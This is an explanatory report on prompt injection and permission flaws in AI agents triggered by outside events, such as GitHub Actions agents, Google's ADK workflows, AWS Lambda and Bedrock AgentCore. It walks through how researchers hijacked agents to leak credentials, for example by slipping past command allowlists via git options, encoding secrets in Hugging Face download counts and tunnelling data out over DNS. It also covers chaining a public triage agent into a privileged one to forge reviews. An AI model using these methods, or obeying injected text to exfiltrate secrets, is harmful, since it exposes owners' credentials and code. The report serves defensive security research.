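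None of the vendors changed the basic arrangement. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan objected that Google's new warnings left the agent's tools unchanged, and said Anthropic should have permitted only the tools a security review needs. He expected his method to work on Claude Code Security Review with a different command, but didn't try it. Anthropic said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

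Elad Meged, of the security company Novee, then showed how long a sequence of such fixes can become. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reported from the Black Hat conference in August that Meged attacked the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their default settings, so that no vendor could blame a customer's configuration. An attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe three rounds with Anthropic's main GitHub Action.

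The Action started when somebody mentioned Claude in an issue. It could edit files and run some commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, on a machine that also held the GitHub token and Anthropic API key. Anthropic's software ran 23 checks on each command, many of them for characters that can add a second command. Meged found that one permitted git command has an option that runs a program given by name, without using any suspicious characters. He could use this option to send out all the workflow's secrets.

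Anthropic then took away most of the commands. Claude Code still approved more than 40 read-only commands automatically, but it confined only some of them to the project's folder. The agent could use one of the unconfined commands to read the secrets and print them in the run's summary. Anthropic first replied that reading files this way was outside its threat model. After Meged showed that secrets could leak through the summary, Anthropic closed that route.

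For the last round, Meged used the agent's tool for fetching web pages, which needed no permission to visit about 98 approved sites. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and see how often people download them. Meged set up 64 repositories there, one for each character that a secret could contain. The agent fetched the repository matching each character of the secret in turn, and Meged reconstructed the secret from the public download counts. Anthropic had patched the product three times in about three months. It is unclear from the notes how an outsider's mention would have passed the Action's check for write access, so it is hard to judge how many people could have used these attacks.

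Meged's attack on Gemini CLI read the secrets from the agent's parent process, as Lisichkin's had, and Google responded by redesigning the agent's trust model. In OpenAI's repository, an issue's text reached a second, more privileged run through files it shared with the first, and OpenAI moved the runs into isolated jobs. According to Witts, the vendors have patched all of these flaws. None of the accounts gives the number of affected repositories, but eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* notes that organisations using the same defaults could have been exposed in the same way.

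### How many public workflows are open to outsiders?

Isbarov and colleagues report that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's Action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. Whether an outsider can attack a workflow depends on the settings in its file.

Wang and colleagues wrote a program that traces text from an event into a prompt, and from the model's answer into later steps. They ran it on 13,392 public workflows in 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519, and after reading each one the researchers judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of the workflows scanned. Other people had already reported 153 of these, which were still unfixed, and the other 343 were new. The Prompt-to-Script route was present in 419 and the Prompt-to-Agent route in 103, with some workflows open to both.

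Most of the exploitable workflows were vulnerable because a script used the model's answer without checking it. Ordinary programming can fix such a script. If the workflow checks the answer against a fixed list of labels before using it, an attacker can do little more than cause it to pick a wrong label.

The figure of 496 is probably too low for the sample, because the researchers found 13 more exploitable workflows among 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and theirs had not. However, they judged the workflows by reading files and did not attack other people's repositories. Fixes were slow. The researchers gave priority to 187 of the new cases, but 102 of the repositories had no private channel for reporting a vulnerability. When they wrote the paper, they had received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

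For the later study *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) collected 9,265 current agent workflows in early October from active repositories with at least 300 commits (saved changes). Of those that start from an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% state which permissions the GitHub token should have.

The weakest group was the 327 workflows whose trigger gives secrets to pull requests from forks. Only 55% of them restrict who can start the agent. A missing check is most dangerous with this trigger, and the researchers detected none in the other 45%. Not all of those workflows are exploitable, because some agent software checks the account itself even when the workflow file does not, and the researchers caution that their labels are not a security verdict.

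### Would stronger models or better filters solve the problem?

Models have improved at ignoring instructions in the text they process. Isbarov and colleagues tested nine models by running real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories. They put up to four attacks per model in the text of an issue or pull request. GPT-4o mini followed both attacks that applied to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash each followed one of four. The other six, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed none.

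The same researchers' attacks succeeded much more often when the instructions were in a configuration file. Coding agents look for a file in which the maintainers explain how they want work done. If a workflow copies an outsider's pull request onto the machine before the agent starts, it copies the outsider's version of this file too. The agent software then presents the file to the model as the project's own guidance, so the model can hardly be expected to distrust it. Seven of the nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed both attacks delivered this way, and only Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. In one comparison, an instruction to reveal the Gemini key failed in every run when it was in the pull request's description and worked in every run when it was in the file.

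For the Gemini tests, the researchers changed Google's trigger to one that gives secrets to pull requests from forks. They reported their findings to the vendors, who may have changed the products since, and all three companies have released newer models.

A clean result in these tests still leaves a lot of room. The researchers ran each attack five times. After five failures in five runs, the true chance of success could be as high as 43.4%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. An attacker who can open issues freely also gets more than five attempts. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

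1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to three success rates. The last column gives the number of test attacks that would all have to fail for the same kind of confidence interval to exclude a higher rate.

| Chance that one event succeeds | Events for an even chance of a success | Events for a 95% chance | Failed tests needed to exclude a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 35 |
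| 1% | 69 | 299 | 381 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 3,838 |

Maintainers would probably notice 69 strange issues in one repository. An attacker can avoid that by sending one issue to each of many projects. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, one attempt against each of the 496 workflows that Wang and colleagues judged exploitable would produce about five successes on average, with an over 99% chance of at least one.

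Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate an attacker's chances. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests on GitHub, all five runs of each attack had the same result, so an attacker may have to vary the text instead of resending it. Results did vary on Hugging Face, where one attack worked once in five runs. An attacker can also practise in private, because the workflow files are public. Daelman and Lisichkin both copied Google's into their own accounts. An attacker could do the same, fail there as often as necessary and send the real project only the version that works.

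A filter in front of the model lowers the success rate further. If a model followed 10% of attacks and a filter independently stopped 99% of them, the combined rate would be 0.1%, and an attacker would need 693 events instead of 7 for an even chance of success. That may be enough protection for an agent with little to steal, but 99% is a lot to expect against an attacker who adapts. Lisichkin reports that the Gemini agent refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name and then ran his commands, which never mentioned secrets.

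Simulated tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with three established test suites that simulate the agent's tools. The best of these, AgentDojo, classed 10 of 14 working attacks as safe, largely because its simulated machine had no saved credentials to steal. The suites' designers had not meant them for GitHub workflows, so a model chosen for such a workflow by its simulation score may be less safe than the score suggests.

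An attack can also cost the owner money without fooling the model. One attack in *GitInject* made the agent consume a lot of paid model time, and it worked on the products of all four vendors tested. Removing the agent's tools didn't stop it, because charges begin as soon as the agent starts. Of the automatic defences tested, only refusing to start the agent for outsiders prevented it.

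## Whose permissions does a triggered agent use, and what can a serverless function leak?

An outsider who steers an agent can do only what the agent's permissions allow. In a serverless system, those permissions usually don't depend on who sent the event. *Invocation rights* cover who may start a function, and on AWS Lambda the owner grants them in the function's policy. *Execution rights* cover what the function may do once running, and come from its execution identity, which AWS calls the execution role.

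When the invoice function opens a finance file, AWS checks whether the function's role is allowed to read it. AWS doesn't consider who caused the run, and couldn't check the supplier's permissions anyway because the supplier has no AWS identity. Every check passes because the mail service is allowed to call the webhook, the webhook code to write to the queue, Lambda to start the function, and the role to read the files. A supplier who is only allowed to send an email can therefore start a run that can read the company's finance files.

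Ordinary functions have the same gap, but an outsider must find a bug to use a permission that the function's code never uses. In an agent, permissions granted only for convenience become available to anyone who can influence the model.

These permissions tend to grow. The Hacker News' *Who Approved This Agent?* (2026) reports that companies add integrations to an agent while its old access remains, often without a clear owner. The article describes an employee's personal agent as the easiest kind to control because it can do no more than the employee can. But if strangers can start the agent, for example by emailing it, they can use the employee's access.

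### An ordinary request is enough

In September 2026, Noma Labs, the research team at the security company Noma Security, described an attack that relies on this gap and called it *workflow identity hijacking*. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* gives an example in which a stranger writes to an organisation's public support address and asks for information from the finance director's latest email. The workflow looks up the information and sends it back.

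Rankiteo's *AI Workflow Identity Hijacking Lets Attackers Steal Sensitive Data Without Prompt Injection*, a summary of the research, describes how such a workflow receives a request from outside and uses a language model to work out what the sender wants. The workflow then searches internal systems with its builder's long-lasting credentials and returns the result to the sender.

Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma Labs, distinguishes this from prompt injection because the model correctly understands a valid request, but the workflow carries it out with the wrong person's authority. Restricting the model's choice of tools doesn't necessarily help, because a workflow with fixed steps can leak the data by running them as intended.

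*Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026) collects comments from security company executives, who have products to sell but mostly make the same point. Ram Varadarajan, the head of Acalvio, argues that a filter cannot catch these requests because they contain no hostile wording. Bradley Smith of BeyondTrust calls the attack the old confused deputy problem, and he seems right. Hardy's compiler also carried out a well-formed request, but its user needed an account on the timesharing system, whereas anyone with an email address can write to a support inbox.

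There is little public evidence. Noma reported a case in a product that IT Brew calls "Google Workflows", and says Google acknowledged the report and confirmed a fix. IT Brew does not explain how the fix works, and neither IT Brew nor Alger mentions any attacker who had used the method.

Levi advises companies to check the sender's address in the first step of a workflow and drop any email from outside the organisation. This suits an assistant meant for employees. It would make the invoice agent useless, since suppliers are outsiders, and it doesn't stop a junior employee from asking for the finance director's email. The mail system also has to verify that the address is genuine. Ordinary code should check the address, because a stranger's text could influence a model's result.

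Smith also recommends an authorisation check between the model's output and any sensitive action, which would work for both kinds of inbox but takes longer to build. He suggests starting with an audit, which he expects to take a week. It would list every automation, identify the least trusted person whose text can reach it, and assess the workflow as if that person were hostile.

### Google's controls for Workspace Studio

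Google's Workspace Studio lets people build automated "flows" across Gmail, Drive and Google's other office applications without writing code. At first, a flow could draft an email but not send one. In August 2026, Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced steps that affect other people, such as sending email, along with controls on what a flow may do.

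A flow still runs under its owner's identity, but it now receives only some of the owner's permissions. Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, explains that Google gives each flow its own client ID, with the permissions its steps require. In his example, a flow that sends email through Gmail cannot open the owner's files in Drive, so an attacker who hijacked it would reach only the owner's mail.

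| Control | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate client ID with fewer permissions | A hijacked flow cannot use everything its owner can | Covers only newly created flows so far |
| Classifiers that look for injected instructions | Google stops the flow when fetched text appears to be steering the model | An ordinary request contains no such instructions |
| Approval before sending outside the organisation | The owner sees the email before it leaves | Depends on an administrator's setting, and on the owner reading carefully |
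| Data loss prevention rules | Administrators can keep Gemini away from chosen Drive files and block or review risky steps | Unavailable in the Business editions, and someone has to define the rules |
| Logs and an access dashboard | Administrators can trace an action to a flow and suspend it | Help mainly after something has gone wrong |

Quinney's example has no AI step. Google publishes the permissions that each type of step needs. They include full access to Drive, Docs and Sheets for steps in which Gemini answers a question, extracts information, makes a decision or summarises text. An invoice flow that reads an email, has Gemini extract the order number and sends a reply would hold permissions for the owner's entire mailbox and all their files. The permissions for a step that only drafts an email also allow sending one. These permissions are an upper limit, and Google's software may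 let the model use less. But they are restricted by type of action, not by which supplier wrote the email.

The approval setting addresses Noma's problem most directly, because the owner, who knows what the stranger should be allowed to see, has to approve the answer. Quinney does not say whether the setting is on by default. Neither of Google's August posts mentions Noma, so it is unclear whether any of these controls is the fix that Noma reported.

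### Only the rights that the sender and the agent share

For a request from outside, the safe set of permissions is the intersection of the agent's rights and the sender's:

usable rights = R(agent) ∩ R(sender)

The table applies this to the invoice agent, with the finance files broken down into the records they contain.

| Right | Agent's role has it | Supplier has it | Safe to use for this email |
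|---|---|---|---|
| Read this supplier's own orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell this supplier what is missing from an invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read another supplier's orders and prices | Yes | No | No |
| Read the payroll file | Yes | No | No |
| Send email in the company's name to any address | Yes | No | No |
| Change the supplier's own bank details in the supplier portal | No | Yes | No |

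This is close to Willison and Bista's rule, which would stop the invoice agent from working if it applied to whole files. When the intersection is applied to individual records, the agent can match the invoice to an order the supplier already knows about. The few safe rights are enough for most of the job.

Some jobs need information that the sender isn't allowed to see. For example, the company may want to compare the supplier's price with a rival supplier's before it pays. It can give the comparison to a separate component that reports to an employee. If the result goes back to the supplier, even "too expensive" reveals something about the rival's price. The company therefore has to consider the access rights of everyone who will read the answer, as well as those of the person who asked.

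The event also has to carry a verified origin, because limiting the function to permissions it shares with the sender gives no protection if the sender's identity is forged. In December 2025, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform, which companies use to automate internal requests. According to Silverfort's *Agent hijacking & lateral movement*, a fixed credential and weak identity checks let agents act for users whose identities an attacker had forged.

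The tool that fetches a record, not the model, should check whether the user is allowed to see it. In laboratory tests from May 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant with invented customers and attacked it in nine ways. In one test, a user asked for another customer's transaction by its number, and the tool returned it because it never checked whose it was. The request looked normal. Unit 42 recommends finding and fixing the tool's flaw and doesn't list content filters as a remedy for this attack.

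For the invoice agent, the lookup tool should take the supplier's identity from the verified event and let the model provide only the order number. A persuasive email might make the model try to look up another supplier's order, but the tool would not find it because it searches only the verified supplier's orders.

AWS can enforce a similar intersection on its own resources. When a program requests temporary credentials for a role, it can attach a session policy, and the credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy permit. A small function with the full role could identify the supplier, request credentials limited to that supplier's folder, and pass only those to the agent. But the agent has to run outside that function, because any code in a Lambda function can read the credentials of the function's role.

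### Credentials inside the function

When Lambda prepares a function to run, it obtains temporary credentials for the execution role (an access key, a secret key and a session token) and places them in environment variables. AWS's software libraries read them from there, so developers don't have to write credentials into their code. Functions that use SnapStart, a feature that shortens start-up, fetch their credentials from a local address instead, but code inside the function can still obtain them.

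An ordinary Lambda function doesn't get its role's credentials from the *instance metadata service*, although some accounts of serverless attacks say it does. That service is a web address where a virtual machine on Amazon's EC2 service gets its credentials and information about itself. Blocking the address, as guides to securing virtual machines often recommend, therefore doesn't protect the Lambda function's credentials.

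An agent with a few narrow tools may have no way to read its environment variables. But an agent that can run commands or Python code inside the function can read them as easily as the AWS libraries can. A tool that opens any file may be enough, since Linux also presents a program's environment as a file. Lisichkin and Meged used this weakness on GitHub's machines to target cloud credentials.

Stolen credentials are more useful to an attacker than control of the agent. Suppose the invoice agent has one tool, which looks up an order by number, but its role may read every file in the finance bucket. An attacker who steers the agent can only ask for orders. With the credentials, the attacker can call AWS from another computer and read the whole bucket, bypassing the tool's checks. The credentials expire, but the attacker may be able to steal new ones by sending the agent another email. Limiting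 the agent's tools therefore doesn't remove the need to limit its role.

Developers often put their own secrets in environment variables too, such as a database password or the webhook's signing secret. Only the webhook code needs the signing secret, so the company should keep it out of the agent's function.

### What one event leaves for the next

Starting a new environment takes time, so after a run Lambda keeps the environment for a while and may reuse it for the next event. Developers call an environment kept this way *warm*. Files in its temporary folder survive, as do variables created outside the code that handles each event. This lets a function open a database connection once and use it many times.

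Reusing an environment can leak private data left over from an earlier run. Suppose the invoice agent saves one supplier's order history in the temporary folder, then processes a rival's email in the same environment. If the agent can list and read files, the rival's email might get it to read that history. A programming mistake can cause the same leak without an attacker. If the code keeps the conversation in a variable that survives between runs, the earlier supplier's text becomes part of the later supplier's prompt.

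An attacker who gets code to run once may also change something that later runs use, such as a file the agent loads each time. Lambda eventually discards the environment, but the customer doesn't control exactly when. The function should therefore create a new conversation for each event, empty the temporary folder and keep the agent from writing to anything that later runs will load. Batching can also mix text from different suppliers, for example when Lambda delivers ten emails to one run and the code passes them all to one agent. A batch size of one avoids this but requires more runs.

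Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots and voice assistants, had a more serious sharing problem. Developers can add *Code Blocks*, Python code that checks a user's input or calls a tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google ran these blocks in an environment that its customers could not see or control. All the agents in a customer's project that used Code Blocks shared this environment. The security company Varonis found no real isolation between the agents and named the flaw Rogue Agent.

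Google's system combined each developer's code with Google's setup code and ran them together. The setup code gave the developer's code access to the conversation history and to a function that made the chatbot reply with a chosen text. Varonis found that the file combining the code was in the shared environment. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports that someone who had compromised one chatbot could silently follow conversations, impersonate the bot and in some cases interfere with other chatbots in the project. The environment could also connect to the internet, according to SecurityWeek, so an attacker could send data out.

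Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Varonis told Axios that it had found no evidence of attacks before then.

### Borrowing a role without sending an event

Many companies give several functions the same role because that is quicker than writing one for each. The invoice agent might then share a role with a function that deletes old records, and so gain permission to delete them, which its job doesn't require. AWS's logs also become harder to read, since they record both functions' actions under one role. A separate role for each function solves both problems, though it gives administrators more policies to maintain.

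A function's role also needs protection from the people and programs that manage functions, because anyone allowed to update the code effectively has the function's execution rights. Someone allowed to change the invoice function's code can add a line that copies the finance files, and the line will run with the function's role at the next event. They don't need permission to read the files themselves, or even to start the function, since a supplier's email will trigger it.

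AWS requires a permission called PassRole to assign a role to a service, and an agent that deploys software usually needs it. If the agent's policy lets it pass every role in the account, an attacker who manipulates the agent could have it create a function, attach an administrator role and run the function, even if the agent has no administrative rights itself. An administrator should therefore list the exact roles the agent may pass and leave out any that are more powerful than the agent's own.

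The default settings of Amazon's own agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, could also let an attacker use an agent's permissions. Developers can set up agents with a starter toolkit that generates their roles. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* found these roles so broad that it called the result "Agent God Mode". According to a summary of the research, also titled *Cracks in the Bedrock*, a default role let an agent read and write the stored memory of every other agent in the account. An attacker who controlled one agent could thus steal another agent's stored data or plant false information in its memory.

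The role also let an agent start any *code interpreter* in the account. A code interpreter is a sandbox in which an agent runs code written by the model. If the interpreter has its own role, the code runs with that role's permissions, not those of the agent that started it. An agent with few permissions could therefore gain those of a more privileged interpreter by starting it, just as the supplier gains the invoice agent's. A developer can close both routes by replacing the wildcards in the generated role with the names of the agent's own memory and interpreter.

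### How well do code interpreter sandboxes hold credentials?

A separate interpreter is worth using because it keeps the model's code away from the function's environment variables, but the sandbox may have credentials too. In Unit 42's investment assistant, the interpreter ran in a container on a Google Cloud virtual machine. The researchers got it to request the access token for the machine's service account, the execution identity on Google Cloud, from the machine's metadata service. Anyone with that token could have acted as the machine. Unit 42 attacked versions built with two agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and attributes the weaknesses to how developers set up and connect the tools, not to the frameworks.

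Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* explains that many AgentCore resources run on Firecracker microVMs, the technology behind Lambda. A microVM can have a metadata service at the same address that EC2 uses, and AgentCore's behaves much like EC2's. Sonrai's early attempts to reach it from an interpreter in the restricted "sandbox" network mode failed, but Sonrai found ways to extract the credentials of the interpreter's role. The metadata address therefore matters on AgentCore, even though it doesn't hold an ordinary Lambda function's credentials.

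The sandbox network mode was supposed to block all external network access. According to a summary of Unit 42's other *Cracks in the Bedrock* report, the sandbox could still use DNS, the system that turns a website's name into a network address. Code in the sandbox can hide data in the name it looks up, and the query travels to a name server that the attacker runs. The server can then send back instructions hidden in its reply.

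Unit 42 also found a weakness in AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the agents. Its metadata service did not require programs to obtain a session token before requesting anything else. An attacker who can make an agent's service fetch an address of the attacker's choice may therefore get that service's credentials with one simple web request.

In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala dates the sandbox report to 7 April 2026, after a disclosure process that began in November 2025. He reports that DNS queries still escaped afterwards in VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to the customer's private network. A customer using this mode should therefore also restrict which names the interpreter can look up. Even then, it is safer to give the interpreter a role with almost no permissions and only the data it needs for one task, so that a leak reveals little.

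An attacker may be able to misuse an agent's tools without leaving the sandbox or stealing anything. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* examined Bedrock Agents, a different Amazon service, using a sample application from an AWS workshop. A supervisor agent passed users' questions to three specialist agents that dealt with energy use, and one of them could open support tickets for solar panel problems it couldn't solve. Acting as a user with access only to the chatbot, the researchers got the supervisor to forward their text unchanged, and the specialist opened a ticket requesting a refund and free credits. The tool's log confirmed that the call contained their content.

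Unit 42 ran this test in its own AWS accounts with Bedrock's protections turned off. It found no flaw in Bedrock, and Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks stopped all the demonstrated attacks once the researchers turned it on. The filter is worth using, but a customer can also ask for an undeserved refund in ordinary words. A tool that rejects undeserved refunds, or a person who checks the requests, would catch both the attacks and the ordinary requests. The AgentCore findings also come from security research, not investigations of real attacks, so they show what a determined outsider could do with these settings but not how often anyone has tried.

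### What separation between customers protects

AWS runs each ordinary Lambda environment in its own microVM and doesn't share it between customers, even when their functions run on the same physical computer. If an attacker takes over the invoice agent and runs code in its environment, that code can't read the memory, files or credentials of another company's function on the same machine unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the microVM software. Finding such a flaw is much harder than tricking the agent with an email.

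This protection doesn't limit how a function uses the permissions the customer gave it. The microVM doesn't stop the invoice function from opening a file that its role may read, and it can't retrieve credentials that have already leaked.

A provider's shared services can also let one customer reach another's data when they act with broad permissions of their own. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes a case in Apigee, Google's service for managing APIs. Google keeps separate usage statistics for each customer. An attacker could use a token from their own Apigee service to replace the table of statistics with a view, a saved query that could draw on someone else's storage. When Apigee's analytics account next read the statistics, it fetched that data with its own permissions. The attack could reach other customers' data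 and Google's shared production storage without breaking out of a virtual machine.

Unit 42 also attacked Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. Starting from one compromised agent and its default permissions, the researchers gained privileged access to data in the customer's project and reached restricted software images and source code in a Google-owned project. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. Customers who keep the default permissions still have to check whether their agent needs them.

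## How can one agent's output start a more privileged agent?

A triggered agent usually produces output, such as a comment, a file or a message on another queue, and that output can be an event that starts another program. Suppose the invoice company adds a second agent that makes payments and accepts requests only from the company's own staff and systems. The invoice agent is one of those systems, because it passes on invoices that match an order. A supplier can't write to the payments agent directly, but an email that manipulates the invoice agent can make it send a payment request, which arrives from an approved sender.

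For this to work, the first agent only has to be able to put text where a more privileged agent will read it, so an audit of the invoice agent alone might find nothing more dangerous than permission to write to a queue.

### GitHub's limit on automatic runs

GitHub blocks many of these chains by default. It gives each workflow job a temporary token, and according to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most actions taken with that token start no new runs. For example, if a workflow uses the token to label an issue, workflows triggered by labels don't run. GitHub made this rule to stop workflows from restarting themselves in a loop, but it also prevents a comment that one agent posts with the token from starting a more privileged agent.

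There are exceptions. Two event types meant for deliberately starting workflows always do so. When a workflow uses the token to open or update a pull request, GitHub prepares new runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them.

The rule doesn't cover the token of a GitHub app or a *personal access token*, which is a credential that acts as a particular user's account. GitHub suggests these tokens to developers who want one workflow to start another. A developer might use one to connect two harmless scripts, and the rule would not limit an agent that later used the same token.

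### A triage agent with a collaborator's account

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is an open-source library for building AI agents. Developers have downloaded it more than 90 million times, according to *Исследователи вынудили ИИ-агента Google атаковать собственный репозиторий* in the Russian magazine Хакер (2026). The public repository for its Python version, google/adk-python, used agents for maintenance. Some agents handled submissions from anyone, while others responded only to people with a role in the project.

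*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how an outsider could use the first group to start the second. The public agent sorted new pull requests, and its three tools let it read a pull request, add a label and post a comment. It commented as adk-bot, an ordinary user account that the repository's owners had made a collaborator, which gave it some access. The agent posted with that account's personal access token, so GitHub's limit on automatic runs didn't apply.

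The stronger agents ran on Google's Gemini models. A collaborator or member could call one by starting a comment with its name, and the workflow passed the rest of the comment to the model as its prompt. The attack had four steps:

1. An outsider opens a pull request with instructions for the triage agent in its description.
2. The triage agent follows them and posts a comment that begins with the Gemini agent's name.
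3. A workflow checks who posted the comment, finds a collaborator and starts the Gemini agent.
4. The Gemini agent carries out the rest of the comment, which the outsider composed.

Lisichkin tested this in a laboratory copy of the repository, with one of his own accounts standing in for adk-bot. At first the triage agent ignored his text, because its system prompt told it to apply the project's contribution guidelines. He then wrote the request so that posting the comment looked like a step in those guidelines, and the agent complied. On the real repository, another researcher had already made the triage agent post a marker the researcher had chosen.

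### What the limited token could do

The maintainers meant the Gemini agent to use only a fixed set of GitHub operations, but its settings didn't restrict its built-in tools, so it could also run commands and read the job's token. The token allowed changes to issues and pull requests but not to the project's code.

Lisichkin first thought the token's rights were weak, but changed his mind after reading RyotaK's point that permission to write to issues includes permission to edit or delete other people's issues. The token could also dismiss reviews and approve changes under the name of GitHub's own automation account, which was enough to fake a review.

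In his scenario, the attacker first earns some trust with honest contributions, then opens a pull request that mixes a real fix with malicious code. A volunteer looks at it and asks a maintainer for a review. The attacker then opens a second pull request solely to take over the agents. The hijacked Gemini agent rewrites the volunteer's comment on the first pull request so that it appears to ask for an automated check. The agent also posts an approval, withdraws the request for a human review and changes the labels. He staged this with two accounts of his own, one playing the volunteer and the other the maintainer.

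A maintainer still had to merge the code, and nobody tested whether an experienced one would have done so based on this record.

### A second path, through an agent that writes code

According to Lisichkin, the maintainers added an agent the weekend after the initial discovery. It was built on Google's Antigravity SDK, a library for coding agents, and two workflows used it. The issue-analyze workflow read new issues filed by the public and posted an analysis as adk-bot. The issue-fix workflow started when a trusted person posted a particular command under an issue, and its agent then wrote a fix and opened a pull request.

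The gate on issue-fix accepted commands from the repository's owner, members and collaborators. Because adk-bot was a collaborator, an outsider could start the fixing agent by opening an issue that led the analysis agent to post the command. The fixing agent then fetched the issue's title, text and comments, so it read the outsider's words directly.

This path was more serious than the first because the job held adk-bot's personal access token, a Google API key and the key to a Google Cloud service account.

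### Why the list of permitted commands failed

The maintainers had tried to contain the agent. Before it ran a command, a script rejected any that contained the special characters that can chain commands together. It then allowed only commands that started with one of two programs, git or GitHub's command-line tool. This looks strict, but Lisichkin found three ways around it:

- Git can start other programs. It has features that run scripts at certain points in its work, and the user can choose where git looks for those scripts.
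- The script checked commands but not file writes. The agent could write any program it liked to disk and then have git run it.
- Both permitted programs worked with adk-bot's token. An attacker who only wanted to act as adk-bot on GitHub didn't need to break out at all.

The second weakness came from a setting that turned on every tool in the SDK, including those that write files, according to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue Could Trigger* (2026). Meged had bypassed the command checks in Anthropic's Action in much the same way. Checking how a command begins does little to establish what it will do, particularly when the agent can prepare the files it uses.

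Google's own guidance now takes another approach. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a sample customer-service agent, built with the ADK, that runs model-written code in a sandbox with no network access and a five-second limit. A coding agent can't do exactly this because it has to reach GitHub, but its maintainers could run the model's commands in an environment without credentials and have a separate, simpler program open the pull request.

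### How far did the bot's token reach?

Pillar's video of the second path starts with an issue and ends with adk-bot's stolen token on a server that Pillar controlled. The Hacker News asked Pillar what environment it had used but had no answer by publication. So there is good evidence that the published design could fail this way, but it doesn't include a run against Google's live agents. Neither Pillar nor The Hacker News reports a real attack or a tampered ADK release.

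The damage that a thief could have done is harder to judge. The job used adk-bot's personal token, whose reach depended on the scope its creator had chosen and the access the owners had given the account, and outsiders could see neither. The workflow file declared permission to write to the repository's contents, but that declaration applied to GitHub's temporary token, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could have changed the ADK's code.

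Being a collaborator doesn't settle the second question, since some collaborators, like the one in Jha's attack, can't change code. The agent's normal work doesn't settle it either, because the workflow had adk-bot push its changes to its own fork and propose them from there, which doesn't require permission to change the main project.

Lisichkin acknowledges this in his text, saying that the token's scope could have been quite narrow, although his timeline calls it "broadly scoped". The cloud key's permissions are a little clearer. Google told him that the key could access Vertex AI, in a project used only for managing GitHub, but did not list its other permissions.

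### Google's response

| Date (2026) | First path: forged review | Second path: code-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Pillar reports it | |
| 5 June | | Pillar reports it |
| 9 June | | Date on Google's patch deleting the workflows |
| 9 July | Google declines a reward and says it has hardened the repository | |
| 16 July | | Google lowers its estimate of the impact |
| 21 July | | Google confirms the fix |
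| 3 August | | No decision yet on a reward |

Google refused to pay for the first report because a maintainer still had to merge any pull request altered with the stolen token, and because Google doesn't reward reports of software supply chain attacks that depend on deceiving a person. It credited Pillar on its Honorable Mentions page instead, and said that other internal processes would have stopped the attacker unless they deceived someone further.

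This is a reasonable rule for a reward programme, since almost any project is at risk if its maintainers can be fooled. It is less convincing as an estimate of the danger, because Google relied on a maintainer's judgement and the attack falsified the evidence the maintainer would have judged by.

On the second report, Google argued that it imports and reviews code internally before the code reaches its codebase. That would make it harder to slip in a malicious change, but it wouldn't protect the credentials on the machine. Google did act on the credential risk by deleting issue-analyze, issue-fix and a third workflow, pr-analyze. According to the patch note, as reported by The Hacker News, it deleted them because they had processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials.

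Lisichkin argues that a public triage agent is reasonable on its own, and so is a review agent reserved for maintainers. He places the fault in the way one could trigger the other. He also credits Google's remaining safeguards, such as required human review, with protecting the repository.

His argument fits the first path better than the second. The analysis agent read strangers' issues, held the same three credentials as the fixing agent and could post in public, so it met all three conditions for theft on its own. It also ran through the same script, with the same faulty command check. An attacker might therefore have stolen the credentials from the first workflow without starting the second, and a reviewer who read only the first workflow's file would have had good grounds to object.

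### Was this the first case in production?

Pillar's blog post calls the discovery the first practical, real-world case of one agent being used to exploit another in a production system. The company's abstract for a poster at the DEF CON security conference, Lisichkin's *I'll just call you*, describes it only as "one of the first documented" agent-to-agent paths that could lead to a supply-chain compromise.

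Two months before the blog post, RyotaK published a similar chain in Anthropic's example workflows. He had reported the misconfiguration in January. In his edited-issue attack, the attacker uses a token from a less privileged triage agent to change a trusted person's text. A real insider then starts the second agent, whereas in adk-python the first agent's own comment started the second. RyotaK stayed within his own test repositories, according to The Hacker News (2026).

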